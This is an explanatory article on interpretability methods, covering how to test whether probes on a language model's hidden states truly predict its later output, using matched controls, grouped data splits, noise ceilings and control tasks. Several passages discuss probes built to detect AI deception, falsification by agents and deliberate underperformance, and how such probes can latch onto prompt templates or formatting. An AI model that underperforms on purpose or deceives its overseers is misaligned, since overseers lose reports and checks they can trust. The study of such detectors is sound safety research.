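# How to test whether a probe really predicts a model's future output: confounds and matched controls

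## What a probe is, and three things "it predicts the output" can mean

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations without changing the network. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, researchers use probes to find out what information the activations carry. Several research groups now use probes to predict a language model's later output from its activations at one moment, including what it will write several words later, how long its answer will be, or what kind of event comes next in its story. Many of these predictions succeed. It is much harder to show that they succeed because the model has prepared its later output, since a probe can also score well by detecting the word the model has just written, how far into the text it is, or which dataset the prompt came from.

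### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, it turns every token of the text so far (the prefix) into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds to each vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this running sum the residual stream in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Its value at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, the software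 appends it to the prefix, and the process repeats.

To build a probe for later output, a researcher lets the model write many texts, saves the hidden state $h$ at some position in each, and records a property $y$ of what the model wrote further on. That property is the target, and the distance to it is the horizon. For a target with several possible values, a linear probe computes

$$\hat{p}(y=j \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot h + b_j)}{\sum_m \exp(w_m \cdot h + b_m)}$$

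which is the softmax function applied to $Wh + b$. Each possible value $j$ has its own weight vector $w_j$ and offset $b_j$. These give it a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat{p}$ for the values that actually occurred. The score that counts is the one on held-out texts, which played no part in the training.

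In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes of this form on 1,000 rhyming couplets and evaluated them on another 200. One probe took the hidden state at the line break after the first line and predicted the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average.

A sparse autoencoder starts from the same hidden states but has no target. It consists of an encoder $E$, which maps $h$ to a much longer vector $z = E(h)$, and a decoder $D$, which maps $z$ back. Training minimises

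$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

averaged over many hidden states. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ towards zero, so that only a few are active on any given token. Each entry, together with the direction that the decoder attaches to it, is a feature. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for structures that also change the model's behaviour when someone manipulates them, but people who work with sparse autoencoders often call any learned unit a feature. A feature that becomes active shortly before a certain word appears is in effect a probe with a single number as its input, and it raises the same questions.

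### Three claims of rising strength

Researchers who write that an activation "predicts the output" may be claiming any of the following:

1. A probe can decode the later output from the activation. On held-out texts it does better than always guessing the most common answer.
2. The activation predicts the later output better than a named control predictor does.
3. The model uses that information to produce the later output.

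A probe can predict a future token correctly even if the model does not yet represent that token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrate this with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose a probe is trained to predict the token five places ahead from the hidden state at the current token. At 6, the correct answer is 16. The hidden state has to carry the information that the current token is 6, because the model needs it to write 8. The probe therefore only has to learn a lookup table that maps 6 to 16, 8 to 18, and so on. It will be right every time, and predicting fifty tokens ahead is no harder than predicting five. But the model only needs to add two at each step, so it need not represent 16 when it is at 6.

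A control predictor shows this by forecasting the same target as the probe from a suspected shortcut alone. In the counting example, a predictor that uses only the current number also scores 100%. So does one that uses only the position, because the number at position $i$, counting from zero, is always $2i$. The probe therefore has no advantage over either. A fair comparison requires a matched control, which has the same examples, target, split into training and test texts, and tuning effort as the probe, so that the predictors differ only in the information available to them.

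Ma and Rui made this kind of comparison on ordinary text. Their control was a unigram model, which predicts from token frequency alone, and they counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the top five guesses. Under that rule, guesses of common tokens such as commas and "the" are often correct. For predictions eight tokens ahead, the probes' accuracy overlapped with the unigram model's at every layer of all three models.

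With fixed weights, the same prefix always yields the same hidden state, so the hidden state cannot hold information about the later output that the prefix lacks. Formally, $I(h;y) \le I(x;y)$, where $x$ is the prefix, $h$ is the hidden state, $y$ is the later output and $I$ is mutual information. No control can therefore show that a probe beats "the text" as such. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, concludes that the object of study is how a model organises and uses information already in its input, and that comparisons with predictors that rebuild the target from the text are part of what the claim means. A researcher can find that a probe beats one particular predictor, given a particular part of the text in a particular form, and this is worth knowing if the report names the predictor.

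Sion's own probe did badly on this test. It looked for the path that a model had not chosen in small symbolic worlds. On 293 test pairs it scored 0.020, while a baseline that saw the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. A follow-up found another shortcut, which is that identifying the chosen path can be enough to determine the unchosen one by elimination. The low score shows only that this probe did not find the information, which the hidden states may still contain.

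Whether the model uses what a probe decodes is a separate question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between all the information that can be decoded from a representation and the part that later computation uses. It recommends removing or changing the information to see whether the later computation changes as expected. A common method is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a hidden state with one from another run and observes the output. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the coming rhyme could be decoded at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but patching at that point redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

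Patching has a similar counting problem. If the hidden states at the token 6 are replaced with those from the token 20, the counting model continues with 22, 24, 26. The number five places later changes from 16 to 30, even though the copied states contained no representation of 30. The patch affects that number through the numbers generated in between.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested all three claims on the same material and got a different answer for each. They had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another language model then picked out 23,355 events and labelled them by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the story's world. Probes at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than fixed guesses based on how common each type was. The researchers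 also compared the probes with control predictors that received embeddings, which are numerical summaries, of the same story text. The probes did better than these controls only for the next event, by 0.041 to 0.090 in average precision, a score with a maximum of 1. The researchers then pushed hidden states along the probe's direction while the model wrote. Strong pushes raised or lowered the share of social events as intended in OLMo-3.1-32B, but the researchers found no comparable steering effect in Gemma-4-31B, which had the best probe scores of the four.

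So these models "look ahead" four events or one, depending on which claim is meant. Of the two models tested for a causal effect, only OLMo showed one. That steering experiment was exploratory, and it shows that steering along the direction can change OLMo's output. It does not quite show that OLMo relies on that direction without steering.

### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen use the word "planning" strictly. On their definition, a model that has read $n$ tokens is planning a token or concept $t$ if it has a representation of $t$ that meets two conditions:

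- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at some later position $n+k$, with $k > 1$.
- Backward planning: the representation causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$, in other words a run-up that $t$ fits.

Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model meets both conditions if a representation of *accountant* makes it write "an" rather than "a", and then "accountant".

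The backward condition excludes representations of a future word that don't affect the words leading up to it. After the words "The capital of Texas", a model may already have a representation of Austin, and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, the model uses that information, and the strongest of the three claims holds. But the word in between, "is", would almost certainly be the same whatever the capital was called. The representation of Austin did not affect that word, so Hanna and Ameisen do not count it as planning.

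Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, make the same division into forward and backward planning, but they require causation only for *successful* planning. They define forward planning as creating an early representation that encodes properties of a later token. For the planning to be successful, that representation must bring about the later token, and the words in between must make that token more likely. They also separate implicit planning, which stays in the hidden activations, from explicit planning, which the model writes out. One of their rhymes illustrates backward planning. Gemma2 9B continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the words that led up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

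Other authors accept weaker evidence of planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of a prompt to predict six properties of the coming answer, including its length and which animal would appear in a story. They conclude that the model exhibits "response planning" if the predictions are non-trivial. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) treats the accuracy of probes for the next eight tokens, which declines with distance, as a "planning horizon". *ParaScopes* (2025) makes a more cautious claim. It found that text decoded from the activations resembled the coming paragraph about as closely as if the decoder had seen five of the paragraph's tokens, and takes this as a sign of "limited plans".

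*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) probably uses the loosest sense of "predicts the output". It defines planning strength as the share of variance in future tokens that the model's embeddings explain. As the context grew, that share rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and approached 1.0 for a Qwen model. A counting sequence would also score 1.0, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the model is planning or the sequence has become easy to continue.

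These findings may well be correct as claims about decoding, but "planning" implies more. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task, a probe on Llama-3 8B reached an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (the maximum is 1). But in every model they patched, transplanting hidden states from another prompt made the model produce that prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The words leading up to the animal did not suggest a plan either. In one continuation, the words before "fox" were "small, curious", which would have suited many other animals.

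### The confounds, and the order of the checks

A confound is anything that predicts the target without any preparation by the model. The most obvious one is the current token. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the setup, had more than half of their total activation on just 30 tokens. Position is another, so *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a study of a plan-related signal that weakens as an agent acts, compares its probe with a predictor given only the step number, on tasks absent from the training data. Local statistics are also a confound, because neighbouring words, topics and image patches tend to be similar, and a description of the current passage is therefore a fair guess at the next. An example's dataset, template or generator can also reveal the answer, and *Decodability is Not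 Causality* (2026) points to highly accurate probes that relied on the format of the task instead of the property they were meant to detect.

A researcher can take the checks in this order:

1. Decide on the claim, the target and the horizon, and build examples whose source does not reveal the answer.
2. Compare the probe with predictors that see only the current token or the position, and use reassigned labels to find out how much the probe can simply memorise.
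3. Control for local statistics and for topics that persist.
4. Separate preparation for later tokens from by-products of predicting the next one.
5. Compare the probe with strong predictors that see only the text or, for an image model, only what is already on the canvas.
6. Change the hidden state and observe both the later output and the run-up to it.
7. Compute how much of the original score is left.

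## Choosing the target and the examples so that the source does not give the answer away

Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide who writes the output it will predict, how many times the model writes it, and which examples to keep for testing. Making any of these choices poorly can raise the probe's score even if the hidden states contain no preparation for the output.

### The model's own text, or someone else's

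A researcher can save hidden states while the model writes, or while it reads a finished text by a person or another model. To test whether the model prepares what it will write, the researcher has to use text that the model writes itself. When the model reads someone else's story, it may prepare a different ending from the one in the text. A probe that decoded this preparation perfectly would then mispredict the actual ending, which a probe that detected only the genre could predict correctly.

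*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), includes a probe on the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash as it read recorded runs of Gemini, a different model. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is good evidence that GLM's activations reflect falsification in the text it reads, but it does not establish whether they predict falsification by GLM itself.

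How predictable a text is also depends on which model wrote it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with a version trained further on human feedback (RLHF). Linear probes on layer 28 predicted the tokens one to three places beyond the one the model was about to write. When each model was tested on its own text, the probes did better for the RLHF model. The RLHF model also writes more predictable text, which could explain the better result without any extra preparation by the model. The base model's hidden states predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model's hidden states predicted the base model's text. A comparison of two models should therefore test each of them on text from both.

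Even with the model's own text, the hidden states should come from exactly the tokens the model processed. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, tested whether probes and other monitors can predict that an agent's run will fail. They fed the stored token sequence back into the model instead of rebuilding the prompt from its template, since a small difference in formatting could have produced hidden states that never occurred in the original run.

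Ma and Rui's couplets and Dong and colleagues' six tasks both use greedy output, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Each prompt then has one continuation, so the label is repeatable. But the model might produce many other continuations when it samples, and the greedy one may not be typical. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found single tokens at which GPT-3.5 suddenly went from low to high confidence in a final answer. If two candidates for such a token are almost equally probable, the greedy label records only one of the two outcomes.

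### One generation or the average of many

When outputs are sampled, a single generation is a noisy label. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the target over several samples, for example ten, or training the probe to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. A probe on the last token of the prompt can at best predict that distribution, because every sample from one prompt starts from the same hidden state. This limit applies to the probes in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025), which predict behaviours such as declining a question or breaking a required format before the model has written anything.

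To judge a probe's score, one needs to know how well any predictor could do. This noise ceiling depends on how much the output varies when the model starts again from the same point. Suppose a model answers four prompts four times each, and the target is the number of words:

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean of runs 1 and 2 | Mean of runs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 120 | 280 | 100 | 200 |
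| B | 280 | 120 | 40 | 160 | 200 | 100 |
| C | 240 | 360 | 480 | 320 | 300 | 400 |
| D | 480 | 320 | 360 | 240 | 400 | 300 |

Each of the last two columns averages 250. The deviations from 250 are −150, −50, 50 and 150 in one column and −50, −150, 150 and 50 in the other. Their products add up to 30,000, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 50,000, so the correlation between the two halves is $r = 30{,}000/50{,}000 = 0.6$. This is the reliability of an average of two runs. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it into the reliability of an average of four runs, or of a single run:

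$$r_4 = \frac{2r}{1+r} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad r_1 = \frac{r}{2-r} \approx 0.43$$

The best possible predictor would output each prompt's long-run average length. Because the measured lengths are noisy, its correlation with them would be $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ for the four-run averages and $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.65$ for single runs. A probe with a correlation of 0.60 is therefore close to the maximum for single runs but well below it for the four-run averages.

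The formulas assume that the noise is independent between runs and about equally large for every prompt. Four prompts are also far too few. If runs 1 and 3 form one half and runs 2 and 4 the other, the same sixteen numbers give a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.6. A researcher would use hundreds of prompts and average over many random splits.

This ceiling holds for predictors that see only the prompt. Partway through an answer, the tokens already written partly determine the outcome, so the repeated generations have to start from that point. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, did this with two small models on mathematics problems, cutting their reasoning at fixed points and sampling four continuations from each. With only four attempts, a case whose true chance of success is one half will succeed at least three times with probability 0.31, and so look solved. Requiring six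 successes out of eight lowers that probability to 0.14. Bulut therefore extended 148 ambiguous cases from four attempts to eight, and 55 of them still had between three and five successes, so a yes-or-no label would have misdescribed them.

An average over generations that is used as a predictor has to leave out the generation it is predicting. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect of this on tau2-bench, a benchmark of tool use in areas such as retail and telecoms, with about four runs for each combination of model and task. Scoring each run by its group's failure rate gave a median AUROC of 0.954 when the rate included the run's own outcome and 0.855 when it didn't.

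### Splitting the data

Suppose a probe is trained to predict, from any token in the opening of a story, which animal will appear later. All tokens of one story share the same label. If token 40 is in the training set and token 41 is in the test set, the probe can succeed by memorising which animal goes with which story. The split must therefore keep each document whole and put all samples from one prompt on the same side. If several prompts come from one template, or several texts from one author model, the test set should include templates and author models absent from the training set.

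Researchers should choose the layer and other settings using only the training data. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split their data by task, then split the training tasks again to choose the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Bulut fixed the analysis in advance and used the test problems once. Confidence intervals also have to account for the groups in the data, for example by resampling whole prompts instead of single tokens.

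Grouped splits prevent a probe from recalling the answers to individual prompts, but it can still learn what hard prompts look like in general. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two repair tasks from the Django software project. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task 0.9. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 18 pairs come from the same task and are ties, which count as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUROC is $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$, although it cannot distinguish failed from successful attempts at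 the same task.

The score is a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same prompt (and the same model, if there are several). It is 0.18 in the Django example but close to zero with thousands of tasks. It was below 0.07% in the study's main collections and at most 0.16% on tau2-bench. With only one generation per prompt, as Bulut points out, $w$ is exactly zero, and a pooled AUROC alone cannot show that a probe's score carries any information about the particular attempt.

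He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 solutions per question and scored the same correctness probes both across and within questions. The gap was large in nearly every case:

| Study | Predictor | AUROC across prompts | AUROC within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Task's failure rate, without looking at the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
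| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Agent's behaviour in its first five turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Bulut | Reconstruction of a published probe, four tokens into the answer | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| He and colleagues | Probe on LLaMA-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| He and colleagues | Probe on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The DeepSeek row is an exception, and the same model's score fell from 0.65 to 0.51 on harder mathematics. A low score within prompts does not prove that the hidden states lack information about the attempt, because a probe trained across prompts may have learned the easier signal instead. He et al. trained new directions on pairs of successful and failed solutions to the same question, and these ranked solutions better. Bulut trained a probe to detect differences within problems but found only a small average signal, concentrated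 in three problems that the model rarely failed. Both within-prompt scores depend entirely on prompts with mixed outcomes, which made up only about a fifth to two fifths of the groups in the agent data.

Comparing answers within prompts can't test a probe at the end of the prompt, because the AUROC is always 0.5. The alternative is to compare the probe with a predictor that uses only facts about the question. Bulut's predictor used the difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts such as the number of characters and equation tokens, and which of the two models was answering. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out problems. Adding signals from the first 512 tokens of the answer raised this to 0.85, with a confidence interval for the gain from −0.054 to +0.167. The interval includes zero, so this result doesn't establish that the early signals help, though a moderate gain is still possible.

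### Artefacts of where the examples came from

An example's dataset or topic can give away its label, just as its difficulty can. If one dataset contains casual questions and another contains proofs, a probe for answer length can score well by telling the two apart. To see how much this matters, a researcher can train a classifier on the source label alone. On LiveClawBench, an agent benchmark with ten topic areas, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave a classifier only the topic area and the difficulty tier assigned by the benchmark's makers. It reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, whereas predictors that used data from the runs reached 0.732 to 0.752. The identity of the acting model alone, out of 17 models, gave 0.568.

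Testing on an unseen dataset reveals the same problem. Dong and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another for the same task, for example from grade-school mathematics to competition mathematics. The probes for answer length and number of reasoning steps became less accurate, but their correlations stayed strong, and the other probes stayed above their baselines. The probes therefore probably didn't rely only on peculiarities of one dataset. They could still have relied on a cue that both datasets share, such as difficulty or the prompt template, which was set per task rather than per dataset. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that the structure of successive reasoning steps carried over between tasks, while the signals of correctness depended much more on the task.

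Templates can reveal the label. If every deceptive example begins with an instruction to deceive, a probe can detect the instruction without using the answer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one family of probes detected whether the model was working under a deceptive prompt, regardless of whether the deception succeeded. Probes trained only on neutrally worded pairs also failed after trivial changes of style. Adding four styles to the training data produced probes that worked on styles they had not seen, so some of the signal persisted when the wording changed. Templates can also distort comparisons between models. Dong and colleagues report stronger results for chat models than for base models, but the chat models received a plain instruction while the base models usually received several worked examples, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

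Changing the format of responses can raise or lower a probe's score. *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, a LessWrong post, took responses in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct deliberately underperformed and put them into a fixed answer template. The AUROC rose by 0.207 for a probe that averaged activations over the whole response, but fell by 0.192 for another probe that averaged only the last four tokens. Because each method had its own probe, the difference could come from the choice of tokens or from the probe's training, and the author later corrected how the training responses were constructed. Still, changing the format while keeping the content is an easy test, and a probe that has learned the content should still work afterward.

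Synthetic examples reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write their couplets, cut off the second lines, and let the tested models complete them, so the target was the tested model's own output but the lines leading up to it were Claude's. They asked Claude for varied topics and rhymes, but acknowledge that remaining biases in the dataset could inflate the probes' accuracy. For instance, if Claude often ends first lines with "fright" and the tested model usually rhymes it with "night", a probe can learn that pair from the training couplets. Testing the probe on rhyme families absent from training, or on first lines by human poets, would show how much it depends on such pairs.

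### Selecting examples after seeing the output

Filtering examples by the model's output can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Researchers sometimes keep only contexts in which the model predicted the text correctly, as *Future Lens* (2023) did. Such contexts tend to be easy for every predictor. Suppose half of all contexts are easy, and a probe is right on 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 55%. Now suppose the model predicts 95% of the easy contexts correctly and 30% of the hard ones. If researchers keep only the contexts the model got right, and the probe's accuracy within each group stays the same, its overall accuracy rises to 73% without any change to the probe. A matched control's accuracy would rise as well, so it belongs next to the probe's, on both the filtered and unfiltered sets.

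Run length also affects selection, but more subtly. In the SWE-agent data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, but the number of runs fell from 79,929 to 35,554 because shorter runs had already ended. To separate growth in the signal from the change in the set of runs, they also followed a fixed group of runs that lasted at least ten turns.

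They also advise against placing checkpoints at a fraction of the finished run. Anyone who takes the hidden state "halfway through" must already know the final length, which may predict the outcome. He and colleagues align solutions by relative progress, which makes sense for comparing finished solutions but not for a forecast made while the model is still writing. Dong and colleagues divided each response into equal segments (for the animal task, only the part up to the word that reveals the animal), so the same limitation applies to their curve, in which accuracy is high at the start, dips in the middle and recovers towards the end.

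### Planning difficulty and a task-identity baseline

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden-state probes with several of these controls at once. The probes predict how difficult a planning problem is, not what the model will write. The researchers gave several models 1,040 questions from eight planning tasks, such as listing the actions that are possible in a given state. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, they estimated two difficulty values for each question, one for reasoning about single actions and their effects and one for reasoning about which states are reachable. They then trained linear probes to predict both values from the hidden states of two Qwen 3.5 models, each time training on seven tasks and testing on the eighth.

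The table gives the mean squared error over the two values, so lower is better:

| Predictor | Qwen 3.5 9B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, best layer | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Task identity only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Surface features of the formal problem, such as the number of actions and plan length | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Hidden states after removing what the surface features predict linearly | 3.37 | 3.60 |
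| Hidden states with shuffled difficulty values | 3.99 | 4.24 |

The hidden states beat every control, and Huang and colleagues conclude that they carry information about difficulty beyond task identity and surface syntax. The comparison with task identity is weaker than it looks. That baseline receives eight numbers, one per task, set to 1 for the current task and 0 for the others. The number for the test task was always 0 in training, so the baseline could learn nothing about that task and had to make the same prediction for all its questions. Its error of 4.00 is almost the same as the shuffled control's for the 9B model. Unlike these numbers, hidden states can represent similarity between tasks, so a probe could apply the average difficulty of a familiar task to a similar new one without distinguishing its hard questions from its easy ones.

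The researchers also tried every layer and chose the one with the lowest error on the held-out tasks, which gave the probe an advantage that the identity and surface baselines did not have. They could have avoided this advantage by choosing the layer using only the seven training tasks.

The surface features matter more for the 27B model than for the 9B model. The 27B model's probe beats the surface baseline by 1.09, but removing what those features predict shrinks the lead to 0.21. For the 9B model, the lead shrinks only from 0.52 to 0.44. The 27B model does worse than the 9B model after the removal, so its apparent advantage seems to come largely from information that overlaps with simple properties of the problem. A more direct test would subtract each task's average difficulty and check whether the probe can still rank the questions within a task.

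## Ruling out the current token, its position and the probe's own memory

Even with well-chosen data, a probe can succeed in some easy ways. As in the counting example, it can learn what usually follows each token, for instance that "time" often comes three tokens after "Once". The token's position can also help, since a letter's sign-off comes near its end. A probe with many parameters can store thousands of such associations in its own weights.

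### Four checks on the current token

The most direct check is to train a second probe on the token's input embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token before any layer processes it. This vector is the same wherever the token occurs, so it contains nothing about the context. If the second probe predicts the later output as well as the first does, there is no evidence that the first used anything except the current token.

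Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this comparison into a measurement. They use a "control function" $c$, which strips the context from a hidden state $R$ and leaves only the word. The gain for a target $T$ is then

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T \mid \cdot)$ is the uncertainty about the target that remains, in bits. They estimated each uncertainty from the held-out cross-entropy of the best of 50 probes, with the same search over settings for the hidden states and the control.

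Their main target was the part of speech of the current word, such as noun or verb, but the same comparison works for later output. In English, the initial uncertainty about the part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on the hidden states of multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences, left 0.23 bits. A probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector learned from text, left 0.39 bits. The gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. It did so in all eleven when the target was the grammatical relation between two words, but the gain was never more than about 12%.

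The result depends heavily on the embedding. When Pimentel and colleagues used a control that learned each word's vector from scratch on the labelled data, the gain rose from 0.16 to 0.41 bits in English and from −0.06 to 0.44 in Basque. BERT's hidden states were the same in both comparisons, so the larger gains came entirely from a weaker control. The negative value for Basque means that the probe on BERT failed to extract all the available information, because a hidden state cannot contain less information than a function of it. Differences of a few hundredths of a bit in either direction therefore mean little.

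A researcher can also split the data by word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs), so that no type is the current word in both the training and test sets. If "Once" is the current word only in the training set, memorising what follows it doesn't raise the probe's test score. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used such a split to test whether Llama, Qwen and Gemma models represent how many times a letter occurs in a word. They put each word in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and did the same with tokens for probes on single tokens.

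This makes a lookup table useless, but the current token can still help the probe. Similar words have similar embeddings, so a probe trained to predict "morning" after "Monday" may also predict it after "Tuesday", even though "Tuesday" was not in its training data. An embedding-only probe trained on the same split will show how much of the score this explains.

Researchers can also hold the current token constant. Ma and Rui's rhyme probe does this by always taking the hidden state at a line break. In ordinary text, a researcher can group the examples by current token, score the probe within each group and average the results. This loses some data because rare tokens drop out. The earlier tokens still vary, so the last word before the line break may well be enough to predict the rhyme, and baselines built on word pairs have to control for this.

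The fourth check uses a copy of the model with random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the token and the context, but training has not shaped them. When the probe predicts later output, the copy should process the text that the trained model wrote, with the same labels, because the copy's own output would be noise. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how small Pythia models learn during training, uses a probe on the untrained model to distinguish what training adds from what was already decodable. It also trains a probe on a matrix of random numbers the same size as the hidden states. Since these numbers contain no information about the text, a held-out score clearly above chance would point to a fault in the data split or the scoring.

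A probe's accuracy on an untrained model can depend on which weights are random. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) kept the trained word embeddings of ELMo, a pre-transformer language model, and left only the layers above them untrained. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3%, almost the same as the 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reset all of GPT-2's weights, and the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The models and datasets differ, but the trained embeddings probably account for much of the contrast. A researcher who wants to know what the layers contribute beyond the words themselves should keep the trained embeddings and randomise the rest.

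### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test of the probe's own memory, which they call a control task. For parts of speech, it works as follows:

1. List every word type in the dataset.
2. Draw one random label for each type, using each label about as often as it occurs in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of a word the label of its type, whatever the context.
4. Train a probe of the same design on these labels and score it on held-out text.
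5. Subtract this score from the score on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

If "dog" is randomly assigned the label "verb", every "dog" in the training and test sets is a verb. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state and remember its label. It can only guess the labels of words absent from the training set, so the best possible control score is the share of test words whose type occurred in training, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

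The labels have to be assigned by type. If each occurrence were labeled at random, the probe could learn nothing that carried over to the test set, and even a probe with a large memory would score at chance.

To adapt the test to later output, a researcher would assign each current token a random later token as its control label. If "small" is assigned "fox", for example, the label is "fox" wherever "small" is the current token. The control score shows how well the probe can learn these pairings.

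Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The multilayer probe, which has one hidden layer between its input and output, beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 points on the control task. Its advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 hardly affected its score on the real task and made it much more selective. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights also helped in some settings. The usual remedy, dropout (switching off random units during training), did not reliably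 help.

Selectivity can be negative. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always pointed to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last. A multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control.

Control tasks can also change how layers compare. A linear probe for parts of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that the probe relies on it. A probe for later output that is most accurate in an early layer may likewise be relying on the identity of the current token.

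### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines, but they object to this one. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because knowing a language includes having memorised its words. A researcher who chooses the probe with the highest selectivity favours one that is bad at memorising, and may therefore miss information in the hidden states.

They also argue that the control task is too artificial. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the stored label for a word seen in training and the most common label for any other word. Its accuracy is $1 - ue$, where $u$ is the share of test words not seen in training and $e$ is the share of labels that differ from the most common one. If $u$ is 5% and $e$ is 85%, the table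 scores $1 - 0.05 \times 0.85$, or about 96%, without any learned parameters.

Pimentel and colleagues instead propose using the most accurate probe available. Any probe's cross-entropy gives a lower limit on the information in the hidden states, and a better probe gives a tighter limit. They accept that, with perfect probes, the gain would measure how much a sentence reveals beyond a single word, which is a fact about language and not about the model. Different models' hidden states would then be distinguished by how easily a probe can extract the information, and they leave it to others to define that ease.

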